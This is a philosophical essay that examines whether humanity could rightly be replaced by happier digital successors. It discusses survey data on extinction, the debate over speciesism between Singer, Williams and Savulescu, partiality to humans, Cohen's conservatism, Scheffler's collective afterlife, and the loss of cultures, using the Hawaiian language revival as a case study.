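*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this prediction on 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The researchers replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Separate groups read different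 versions.

| What the catastrophe does | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

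Parfit's prediction was right. Most people seem to focus on the victims, and far more people see extinction as uniquely bad when the scenario involves fewer deaths or the loss of a better future, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Among people who considered reducing extinction risks their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

The last row doesn't show whether participants cared about happiness in general or only human happiness, because the utopia in the story belonged to humans and participants in this version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. If people mind extinction mainly because it prevents a wonderful future, they might not mind it if successors had that future instead, which would help Shiller's case. To find out, researchers would need to add an outcome in which every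 human dies and happy machines carry on.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither, though they didn't ask about successors either. In their first pair of surveys, 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants called it bad, while 6% and 9% called it good. People tended to think it bad even if it was painless, and one of their main reasons was the loss of all human progress. This suggests that many of them object to humanity no longer existing, as well as to the process of dying out. But in a separate survey, Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social goals, below reducing homelessness and above improving transport.

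Polls about AI come closer to Shiller's question. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, in which 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. But these people were judging a world they would live in themselves, and someone could dislike having AI rulers without objecting to happy machines a thousand years from now.

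People may also object to replacement because they doubt that machines feel anything. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. According to *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people even accept shutting down AI systems that claim to be conscious and ask to keep existing. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of 767 members of the public found that 44% thought having emotions contributes "a great deal" to whether a being deserves moral consideration, compared with 25% for intelligence. Someone who thinks that feelings matter most, and that machines have none, can reject replacement without disagreeing with Shiller about what people owe to future generations.

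## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Some people would oppose replacement even if they were certain the successors would be conscious and happy, because the successors wouldn't be human. Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for thinking this way. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to sound like "racism". If species is like race, then anyone who prefers humans to better successors is a bigot.

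### The comparison with race

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* made the comparison between racism and favouring humans famous. He argues that racists go wrong by giving more weight to the interests of their own race when these clash with the interests of others. A burn hurts as much whatever the victim's skin colour or species, if the victim can feel it to the same degree. So someone who lets a small human interest override a larger animal one is making the same mistake as a racist, but with species instead of race.

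People usually justify preferring humans by saying that humans are more intelligent. Singer replies that a newborn baby reasons less well than an adult chimpanzee. Anyone who would experiment on the chimpanzee but never on the baby must therefore be relying on species, not intelligence.

Singer thinks some lives are more valuable than others. He holds that killing is more serious when the victim is self-aware, rational or able to govern its own life, and that we should check for these features in each individual. By that standard, a conscious machine that had them would be a person, and its lack of human parents wouldn't matter.

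In IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, the transhumanist James Hughes calls people who tie rights to the human genome "human-racists". He compares the coming dispute with earlier ones in which opponents of equality insisted that women and Africans were biologically incapable of it.

### Important to whom?

The best-known reply is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published after he died in 2003. Williams observes that people once took for granted that humans mattered to the universe. Renaissance writers thought humans were splendid and Luther thought they were wretched, but both assumed that God was watching closely. In his view, modern people who feel insignificant compared with the universe make a similar mistake, because they think humanity has fallen short of a cosmic standard of importance when no such standard exists.

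If there is no cosmic point of view, people who favour humans need only claim that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important absolutely. Williams could ask Faggella, much as Samuel does, who would find his "worthy successor" more valuable than humans.

This isn't enough to answer the charge of bigotry, since a white supremacist could say that white people are more important to *him*. Williams therefore compares how the two attitudes work. Few racists have thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason. When challenged, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, a false claim that helped keep racists in power. But people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building treat "it's a human being" as reason enough to help.

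Williams then asks why self-awareness and rationality should matter if being human doesn't. Singer's supporters could say that we value those features. But we value being human too. They could instead say that a world containing rational beings is simply better, but then they seem to be appealing to the cosmic point of view again.

Utilitarians often appeal instead to an ideal observer, an imaginary onlooker who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no sane being who felt all that pain would find much consolation in the pleasures. Grau may be right, but a utilitarian doesn't need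 anyone to feel it all. Just as an accountant can add up a town's debts without feeling poor, a superintelligence might add up the world's suffering without feeling it.

### Benevolent aliens

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines reasonable, kindly aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to instability and injustice, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

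Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams compares this to a people's loyalty to its culture when a stronger group wants to absorb it. He thinks humans already rely on loyalty to their species whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to mention it, because no other animal can appeal to its own loyalty in reply.

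Williams asks how far the collaborators would go, without trying to prove the resisters right. Suppose the collaborators accept only principles that any rational being could share, and the aliens decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who felt reluctant would have to suspect that this was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

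Singer's reply, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever conclude that removing humanity was the only option. But if it really were, he argued, people should reject the instinct to back their own species, just as they should reject "my tribe, right or wrong".

Singer is right that loyalty doesn't settle what people should do, since a soldier can be loyal to an army that massacres civilians. But Williams needs only the weaker claim that the resisters aren't being irrational. The resisters can also complain that nobody asked their permission, which has nothing to do with species. People would be just as angry if their own government painlessly edited their opinions. So the aliens' proposal is a poor test of species loyalty, because a person without that loyalty could still resist it.

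### What do we owe the gods?

Savulescu attacked Williams's essay in a 2009 chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", which Grau quotes at length. Savulescu thinks that what matters is being a person, regardless of species.

He argues that the difference Williams sees between racism and favouring humans is a historical accident. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could have offered bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that Williams admitted the difference didn't prove him innocent of prejudice. Grau reads Williams fairly, but his reply doesn't answer the charge of prejudice.

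The difference also has a simple explanation. Racists had to make excuses because their victims could demand them. As far as anyone knows, only humans understand the claim that humans come first, so nobody outside the favoured group has ever asked for a justification. Digital minds could ask for one, and if humans replied that these minds were unfeeling or stupid while knowing otherwise, humans would be doing just what racists did.

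Savulescu also changes the example of the fire so that the people in the building are permanently unconscious. Rescuers wouldn't go to such lengths for them, he says, so rescuers value persons and not humans as such. Grau answers with the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that people don't eat their dead. A corpse isn't a person, but it still matters to us that it was a human being. Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible if personhood matters a great deal and being human matters somewhat.

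Savulescu also imagines that half the population turns out to be made of silicon. Hardly anyone would love their husband less on learning he was one of them, so Savulescu concludes that species is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being differs from the biologist's, and that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human. He notes that Patrone (*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, 2013) also takes Williams to mean more than a biological category by "human". This reading protects Williams from the objection, but it makes his view less useful against successionists. If a silicon husband can be human in the sense that matters, an upload probably can too, and so perhaps can an AI that grew up among people.

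They also disagree about where reasons come from. Savulescu says that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. He thinks that on Williams's theory, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that on Williams's theory, people can discover reasons by thinking through what they already care about. He adds that if some reasons don't depend on anyone's desires, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. So neither theory of reasons settles whether favouring humans is a prejudice.

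Savulescu allows that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens, as it might justify a soldier's desertion. But he also thinks people might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

### A narrower defence

Savulescu later co-wrote a more modest defence of favouring humans, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016). It starts from partiality, which means giving extra weight to those with whom one has a special relationship. A woman may save her brother from drowning instead of two strangers, but sharing a race with one stranger would not justify saving him instead of two others. Anyone who defends favouring humans this way therefore has to show that sharing a species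 is more like having a brother than like sharing a race.

They think that a rescuer who can save only one individual from a fire must choose a kindly alien who is a person over a permanently unconscious human. If the alien and the human are both persons, they think it plausible that she may save the human because it is human.

To explain why it can, the same three philosophers turn to loyalty between citizens in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They borrow from Thomas Hurka, who thinks such loyalty depends on a shared history and on the good that the history has produced. A former SS soldier has a shared history with his old comrades but shouldn't favour them, because what they did together was evil. A man has no reason to favour an exact replica of his wife, because he has shared no life with it. Citizens who have never met may still have built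 a health service together. Humans, likewise, developed their powers of reasoning over a common history, and produced science and art along the way. (The three also draw on G. A. Cohen's idea that people may keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something better.)

They are slightly inconsistent about how strong this partiality is. In the chapter on the two fires, they say it gives "only very weak reasons", which apply once people have met their duties to all persons. If it only breaks ties, a rescuer may save ten humans instead of ten aliens, but not instead of eleven. In the paper on citizens, they add that humans might be permitted to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point". Partiality would then have to outweigh some difference in value. For example, if a human counted 1.2 times as much as an alien, the rescuer could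 save ten humans instead of eleven aliens, but not instead of thirteen.

Neither version looks strong enough to answer Shiller. In the earlier example of replacement, a generation of successors had fifty times as much well-being as a generation of humans, so someone who added up well-being would have to count human happiness roughly fifty times as heavily to prefer humans. But the successors in Shiller's case don't exist yet, so nobody has to leave one in a fire. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue that a being isn't harmed by never coming into existence, so even fairly weak reasons could justify refusing to replace humans with superior posthumans. Their defence is most useful here, because it can grant that a future being's happiness counts for something, as long as a reason to create someone is much weaker than a reason to save someone. Shiller would deny that the reason to create successors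 is weak enough to justify refusing.

Their argument doesn't rule out everything that worries opponents of transhumanism. Longer lives would preserve much of what people value about being human, and a species that changed gradually could keep its connection with its past, as a child does in growing up. They acknowledge that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two philosophers whose work they rely on, doubt that partiality to humanity makes sense, and that if these doubts are justified, this partiality may just be speciesism.

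### Are eight billion strangers like a family?

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a more personal argument in *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would never kill or sterilise her relatives so that "smarter, kinder, happier people" could replace them.

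Hardly anyone would, but we learn little about partiality from this, because it would be just as wrong to do it to a family of strangers. Shiller doesn't propose to force anyone either. A better example for Panickssery would be a couple who can either have a child of their own or raise an unrelated child whom a clinic has designed to be kinder and cleverer. Many couples would have their own, and few people would call them bigots for it.

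She says biology has hardwired this preference into her. One reader replied that biology had also given them a wish to hurt their opponents, which they worked hard to suppress. People can have an impulse without endorsing it. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because a preference for humans need not sabotage the other things we want, as a taste for hurting people does. But a preference for humans might also sabotage them if it left no room for happy machines.

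A species is also very different from a family. Relatives usually know and have looked after one another, and nobody has done that with eight billion people. All humans share common descent and, to some extent, a common life. Descent alone is a bad basis for loyalty, because racists appeal to it too. The common life is a more promising basis. A nurse in Lima uses medicines that people in other countries developed, and she may have learned from books by people who died centuries ago. Pugh and colleagues also suggest that her life would have less meaning outside this common human enterprise.

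But digital minds could join the enterprise. After working beside one for thirty years, the nurse would share more history with it than with the people of North Sentinel Island, and would have done more good with it. Pugh and colleagues say that only humans took part in the history that produced human reasoning, but it would be strange if what her ancestors did 100,000 years ago mattered more than those thirty years. The tie between humans is real but weaker than a family tie, and some machines might come to share it.

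### What partiality permits

A mother may spend her savings on her son's education and nothing on a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's savings for him. If she is a judge, she may not acquit him because he is her son.

Partiality to humans should have similar limits. People may prefer that humanity survives, have human children, leave them their property and decline to build successors, but they may not enslave existing digital minds or delete them to free up electricity. McMahan, quoted by Pugh and colleagues, says that membership of the same species could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans, and wouldn't reduce what we owe to anyone else. Williams wasn't defending cruelty either, and pointed out that being *humane* includes showing compassion to animals. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing".

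Partiality also gives a person a reason for her own choices without giving her authority over other people's. A grandmother may hope that the family line continues, but she can't order her grandchildren to have children. Similarly, someone who loves humanity may refuse to take part in a gentle extinction, but she needs a different argument to forbid her neighbour from building a successor, such as the danger to everyone else.

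### If successors prefer successors

If humans may favour each other because of what they have been through together, digital minds may do the same. Panickssery accepts this about families. She values her own family more than other people's, but thinks it would be "weird" to tell other people to value hers more than their own. So humans who have relied on partiality can't then insist that successors be impartial.

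People who want impartial treatment from successors have more reason to agree with Singer. An impartial successor would give a human's pain the same weight as an equal pain of its own. But it would also give full weight to the enormous gains super-beneficiaries would get from resources, so humans might lose most of their resources to them without anyone being prejudiced.

Williams wouldn't have demanded impartiality. Nozick argued that if people may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, much cleverer visitors may eat people. Williams replied that meat-eaters may care how much an animal understands, not how much less it understands than they do. He also thought it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights when they were about to eat us. He quoted the egoist philosopher Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself". That is good advice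 for people who can fight back, but humans who couldn't would need an argument that their attacker might accept.

*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an essay from Speaking of Research, a group that supports experiments on animals, considers whether superior aliens called Gorgons could experiment on people. It answers that they wouldn't if they were moral, because "all moral agents in our universe are created equal". It adds that even humans have imagined such a rule, in science fiction about explorers who may not interfere with less developed civilisations. Fiction is poor evidence of what powerful beings do, and real explorers have seldom been so restrained. But humans could appeal to the essay's principle without contradicting themselves, because it protects them as moral agents and not as humans. They could hold that everyone owes all persons a certain basic respect, and that beyond this each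 may favour its own. Successors would then have no right to experiment on humans, just as humans would have no right to enslave digital minds.

Humans could still lose almost everything above that minimum. Suppose a bank run by digital minds always favours the digital applicant when a human and a digital applicant are equally likely to repay a loan. This is the mildest form of partiality, since it only breaks ties, and it would do little harm if half the banks favoured humans instead. But if successors ran every bank this way, a human would never win a tie, and the same thing could happen with jobs and contracts.

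Williams noticed that people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He called the reason for this a good question but didn't pursue it. The example of the banks suggests that favouritism by a group that controls everything shuts other people out, while favouritism by a weak group mostly doesn't. If so, humans living under successors could favour one another and still object when successors did the same. But humans would have to accept the same limit on favouritism while they were the stronger group. At present humans own the banks and can switch off the machines, so if any of the machines has moral standing, human favouritism needs to be watched more closely than theirs.

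## What would be lost if human cultures ended?

The history that humans share consists largely of things they do together. They speak about 7,000 languages, pray, cook, sing at weddings and argue about their customs. Successors might live far better lives than humans and do none of this. On the total view, their extra well-being would more than make up for the loss. Many people would still feel that something irreplaceable had gone. They might be right, or they might only be attached to what they know.

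### Keeping a good thing when a better one is available

G. A. Cohen, a socialist, thought there was some truth in this conservative feeling. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that Michelangelo could destroy the statue and use its unique material to make a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be even more beautiful. On Cohen's view, people should still keep *David*. Anyone willing to make the exchange values its beauty but not the statue itself. Similarly, someone who loves Welsh poetry wouldn't think a new language with slightly better poems made up for the loss of Welsh.

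Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. Michelangelo's *David* has particular value, as the particular valuable thing it is. An old wedding dress has personal value because of what it means to the woman who wore it. A song that people learned from their grandmothers would have personal value while those people lived. If humans died out, nobody would be left for it to have personal value to, so only particular value could make the loss of human songs regrettable.

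Pugh and his co-authors suspect that particular value is fairly weak. In a second version of the story, Michelangelo has enough material to make *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes her, he thinks of an even better statue, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Most people would mind this much less, though *Eve* exists just as much as *David* does. She has no history of people admiring her. If history matters this much, old human cultures have a strong claim to survive, unlike a culture that successors invented last week.

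Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify replacing something. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the condition for replacing *x* with *y* as

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets because it already exists. If a way of life is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, people should refuse a replacement worth 115 and accept one worth 125. If well-being measures what a way of life is worth, that of the successors in the earlier example of replacement would be worth 5,000, and no moderate bias could outweigh that. Cohen's conservatism gives people a reason to refuse small improvements and to regret large ones, but it doesn't refute Shiller.

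Bader also points out that the replacement gets extra weight once it exists. If somebody wrongly brings in the way of life worth 115, the one worth 125 is no longer enough of an improvement to replace it. So the bias would protect human cultures only until something replaced them, and would then protect the successors' cultures against anyone who wanted the human ones back.

### Would this have blocked past improvements?

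An obvious objection to Cohen is that almost every good thing people now have replaced something else. Printing ended the work of most scribes, and hardly anyone thinks Gutenberg should have held back for their sake. Pugh and his co-authors add that average scores on intelligence tests have risen for generations and that people have become much less violent over history. A principle of resisting these changes would be a bad one.

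Pugh and his co-authors begin their answer with Cohen's example of All Souls, his Oxford college. The college has added plumbing and electricity and replaced quills with computers, and it is still recognisably All Souls. It would lose something if the fellows turned the chapel into a gym or built a glass tower in the main quad. Pugh and his co-authors call a change "organic" if it keeps a thing's connection with its own history. Speed doesn't determine whether a change is organic, since wiring the college in a week wouldn't spoil it, and taking fifty years to build the tower still would.

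This is a good answer, though they admit that the idea of organic change is hard to define. The idea suits cultures especially well, because the people in a culture are always altering it. But it may allow more than Cohen wanted. He found it "ghastly" to imagine a man gradually replacing his own flesh with artificial parts. If machines learned languages and arts from humans and slowly adapted them, that might be organic change too.

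In their chapter on partiality, Pugh and colleagues also worry that Cohen may simply be describing status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever happens to exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, defends the habit in moderation. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and it hurts to lose them. Someone always ready to exchange a home or a spouse for a slightly better one would never be content. This defence is sensible, but it makes the reason to keep a culture depend on people being attached to it.

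### If nobody came after us

People also seem to be attached to a future they won't see. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) used two thought experiments to support his claim about how people would react to humanity's approaching end. In the first, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. The second comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone alive can expect a natural death, but humans have become infertile.

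Scheffler predicts that most people would react to either scenario with profound dismay. The infertility scenario is more revealing because nobody in it dies early, so people who despaired would be grieving for strangers who would never exist. Yet few people are distressed that everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years.

Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities that Scheffler thinks people might stop valuing. They include medical research, political activism, building roads and having children, and perhaps also art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that people's own survival matters less to them than the survival of the human race in one specific sense: humanity's imminent disappearance would do more than their own deaths to stop them from treating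 other things as important.

Traditions depend especially directly on the future. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scheffler thinks taking part in a tradition lets people see themselves as "custodians" of its values. A man who teaches his granddaughter to carve masks is passing on something he received. If she will be the last person to carve them, he can still enjoy the lesson, but he can't be a custodian in the same way.

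Scheffler is predicting how people would feel, and he may exaggerate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would go on valuing comfort, pleasure and anything else they value for its own sake. Dying people still listen to music. Scheffler's conclusion is most convincing for activities meant to benefit later people or to be continued by them, which make up a large part of any culture.

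### Artificial offspring

Our successors might not have to be human. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts Scheffler's conclusion and uses it to recommend building human-like robots. People in the infertility scenario mourn for strangers, so they can't be missing their own biological descendants. Danaher thinks they miss beings who think as they do, care about similar things and will carry on their projects. Robots could do that, perhaps more reliably than humans. They wouldn't need oxygen, and they could withstand radiation, live long enough to reach other stars and pursue knowledge without tiring. Danaher wants people to have both children and robot offspring, mainly because the prospect of robust heirs would make present lives more meaningful.

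He tests the idea by returning to the doomsday scenario and imagining that the next generation consists entirely of robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He thinks you would feel much the same despair if a meteor or a computer virus were going to wipe them out thirty days after your death.

Perhaps you would, but this shows only that people could mind losing such heirs, not that they would accept them in place of human ones. To test that, we should change the infertility scenario so that no more babies are born but Data and others like him carry on. This might greatly comfort someone compiling a star catalogue, but probably not a midwife with an apprentice.

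Danaher also says in a footnote that artificial offspring should not be superintelligent. He thinks their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because beings who were too different might stop caring about human projects. This restriction makes his argument much less useful to successionists, since the argument gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would carry on human culture.

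### Practices that need a body

Danaher considers the objection that human values come from having a human body. He replies that the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering don't seem to require one. His reply is plausible for number theory, but much less plausible for most everyday human activities.

Some human traditions depend on having a human body and a human lifespan. Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan. A being that never ate could say the prayers and work out the time of sunset, but it couldn't fast. A lullaby is for getting a baby to sleep, and a coming-of-age ceremony requires someone who has been a child. In the traditional story of the Buddha, Prince Siddhartha begins his search for enlightenment after seeing an old man, a sick man and a corpse. Beings who didn't age, fall ill or die could still learn from Buddhism, since they might crave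 things and lose them, but its teachings about ageing, illness and death would no longer describe their own lives.

Death also makes a difference to art. In the *Iliad*, Achilles has to choose between a long life and lasting fame. The gods can't make that choice, and their quarrels are often comic because so little is at stake for them. Unlike the gods, Danaher's robots could still be destroyed by violence, accidents or the loss of power, so they could be brave and could mourn for one another.

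Successors might also understand practices they couldn't take part in. A historian can write well about monks without taking vows, and readers who have never held a spear love the *Iliad*. If so, the old works would keep an audience. But nobody would write new lullabies for a child who wouldn't sleep, or change a family recipe because the children hated it.

Engineers could preserve the meaning of practices such as fasting and funerals by building successors who get hungry, grow old and die. A digital mind that felt hunger might really fast, even if it broke the fast with virtual bread. But successors were supposed to have better lives than humans partly because they would be free of these burdens, and it would be hard to justify making someone mortal to preserve funerals.

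### Is humanity valuable in itself?

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that there would be more happy lives, but happy successors could provide those just as well. Frick prefers the other, that humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake. People who cherish something in this way want it to continue, but don't necessarily want more of it. Egyptians who treasure the Great Sphinx, for example, don't need a second one. So Frick can hope that humanity survives for a very long time without wanting as many humans as possible.

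Frick also describes a world in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. The human species survives there, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is gone. On his view, then, what people inherit from one another is part of what is worth preserving.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns points out a problem with using Frick's view to argue against replacement. To explain what is special about humanity, Frick mentions language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Conscious machines might have all of these, in which case what is valuable about humanity could outlive every human. Some philosophers welcome this conclusion. Toby Ord, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, uses "humanity" about as broadly as Greaves and MacAskill use "human", so it would include new kinds of moral agents.

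Finneron-Burns rejects this view. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and supports this with Williams's point that something can matter to us without mattering to the universe. Her definition fits what many people care about, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't see why bodies matter. Fasting and lullabies suggest a better answer, that much of human culture is about living in a human body.

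### Recorded, simulated and living culture

Even successors who couldn't take part in human cultures might want to preserve them. They could record a culture in texts, films and recipes, or simulate it, for example with a program that chats in perfect Hawaiian or unfeeling robots that dance at a staged wedding. Neither would keep the culture living, because that requires people whose lives depend on it and who therefore quarrel over it and change it. Conscious digital minds might live in a human culture rather than simulate it, if its festivals and obligations mattered to them, though an observer might not be able to tell the difference.

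The history of the Hawaiian language shows that a people and its records can survive while much of its living culture is lost. A group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893. Three years later, the new government made English the language of instruction in schools. About 150 schools taught in Hawaiian in 1880, and none did by 1902. By the early 1980s, fewer than fifty children spoke the language fluently, many of them on the small, privately owned island of Niʻihau.

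The Hawaiian people survived. Census takers counted about 40,000 people of full or part Hawaiian ancestry in 1900 and more than 150,000 in 1980. Libraries also still held most of the more than 100,000 pages that Hawaiian-language newspapers had printed between 1834 and 1948. But only living speakers can coin words for things those newspapers' writers never saw. Parents and teachers opened the first Hawaiian-language preschool of the revival in 1984, and speakers today have a word for "computer", *lolouila*, which means "electric brain". By the early 2010s, about 18,000 people in Hawaii told the census that they spoke Hawaiian at home.

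The revival is a problem for Cohen's view because a bias towards what exists would have favoured the English-only schools of 1980 over the Hawaiian schools they had replaced. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this implication but saw it as a shortcoming. Quigley's own theory handles the case better, because attachment to something can outlast it and fade slowly. Many Hawaiians in 1984 wanted back the language their grandparents spoke.

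Human replacement would differ from this case in several ways. Much of the wrong in Hawaii was that outsiders took over a country and its schools, whereas Shiller's gentle replacement involves no conquest. Most pupils had already moved to English-language schools before 1896, often because English led to better jobs, and that shift is closer to gradual disempowerment. Hawaiians who grew up speaking English also still ate, aged, raised children and buried their parents. They kept dancing hula and growing taro, so they lost only part of their culture and could recover some of what they had lost. If humans died out, nobody would be left who could revive human culture as their own.

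On the other hand, superintelligent successors could keep far better records of human cultures than newspapers do. They might be able to recreate humans from stored DNA and raise them in a human language. But the children would need someone to teach them how to use it in daily life, as elderly native speakers did in Hawaii.

### The case for letting cultures end

When people stop speaking a language, things can go badly only for the speakers, because a language or a culture isn't a being. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argued similarly from a contractualist theory like Scanlon's, which considers only individuals' objections. On that theory, the reasons against human extinction are the pain, early death and psychological trauma of people who exist, and the loss of civilisation isn't one of them. The dismay Scheffler describes would be a trauma of this sort,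 but it would end with the last generation.

Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. *Homo sapiens* won't last forever, so some generation will face the end whatever people do now.

Some cultural practices are worth remembering but not continuing. Chinese families largely stopped binding their daughters' feet within a few decades in the early twentieth century, and the tiny shoes now in museums are a sufficient record of the practice.

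Successors might also create much richer cultures than humans have. Fast digital minds could go through a thousand years of art and argument in one year. *Beowulf* survives in a manuscript about a thousand years old, and English speakers today can't read it without studying its language. The successors' literature might change each year as much as English literature has changed since *Beowulf*. Human descendants wouldn't preserve present cultures unchanged either, and few people today regret that Londoners no longer live as they did in 1026.

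But the Londoners of 1026 had children who changed the city gradually, and nobody emptied it to make room for a better one. The two main arguments for letting cultures go are also in tension. If a culture matters only to those who live in it, the successors' richer cultures are good for the successors and don't make up for what humans lose. If a rich culture is worth having regardless of who lives in it, the end of human cultures is a real loss, though a greater gain might outweigh it. A defender of replacement could avoid the tension by appealing only to how much the successors would enjoy their cultures, but that would be Shiller's argument again, and the richness of the cultures would add nothing to it.

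Both kinds of culture could also exist at once, and human cultures don't need many people to survive. About half the world's languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. With 10,000 speakers each, all 7,000 languages could survive in a population of 70 million, less than 1% of the present one. The few small communities that Shiller was willing to keep could save only a handful of languages.
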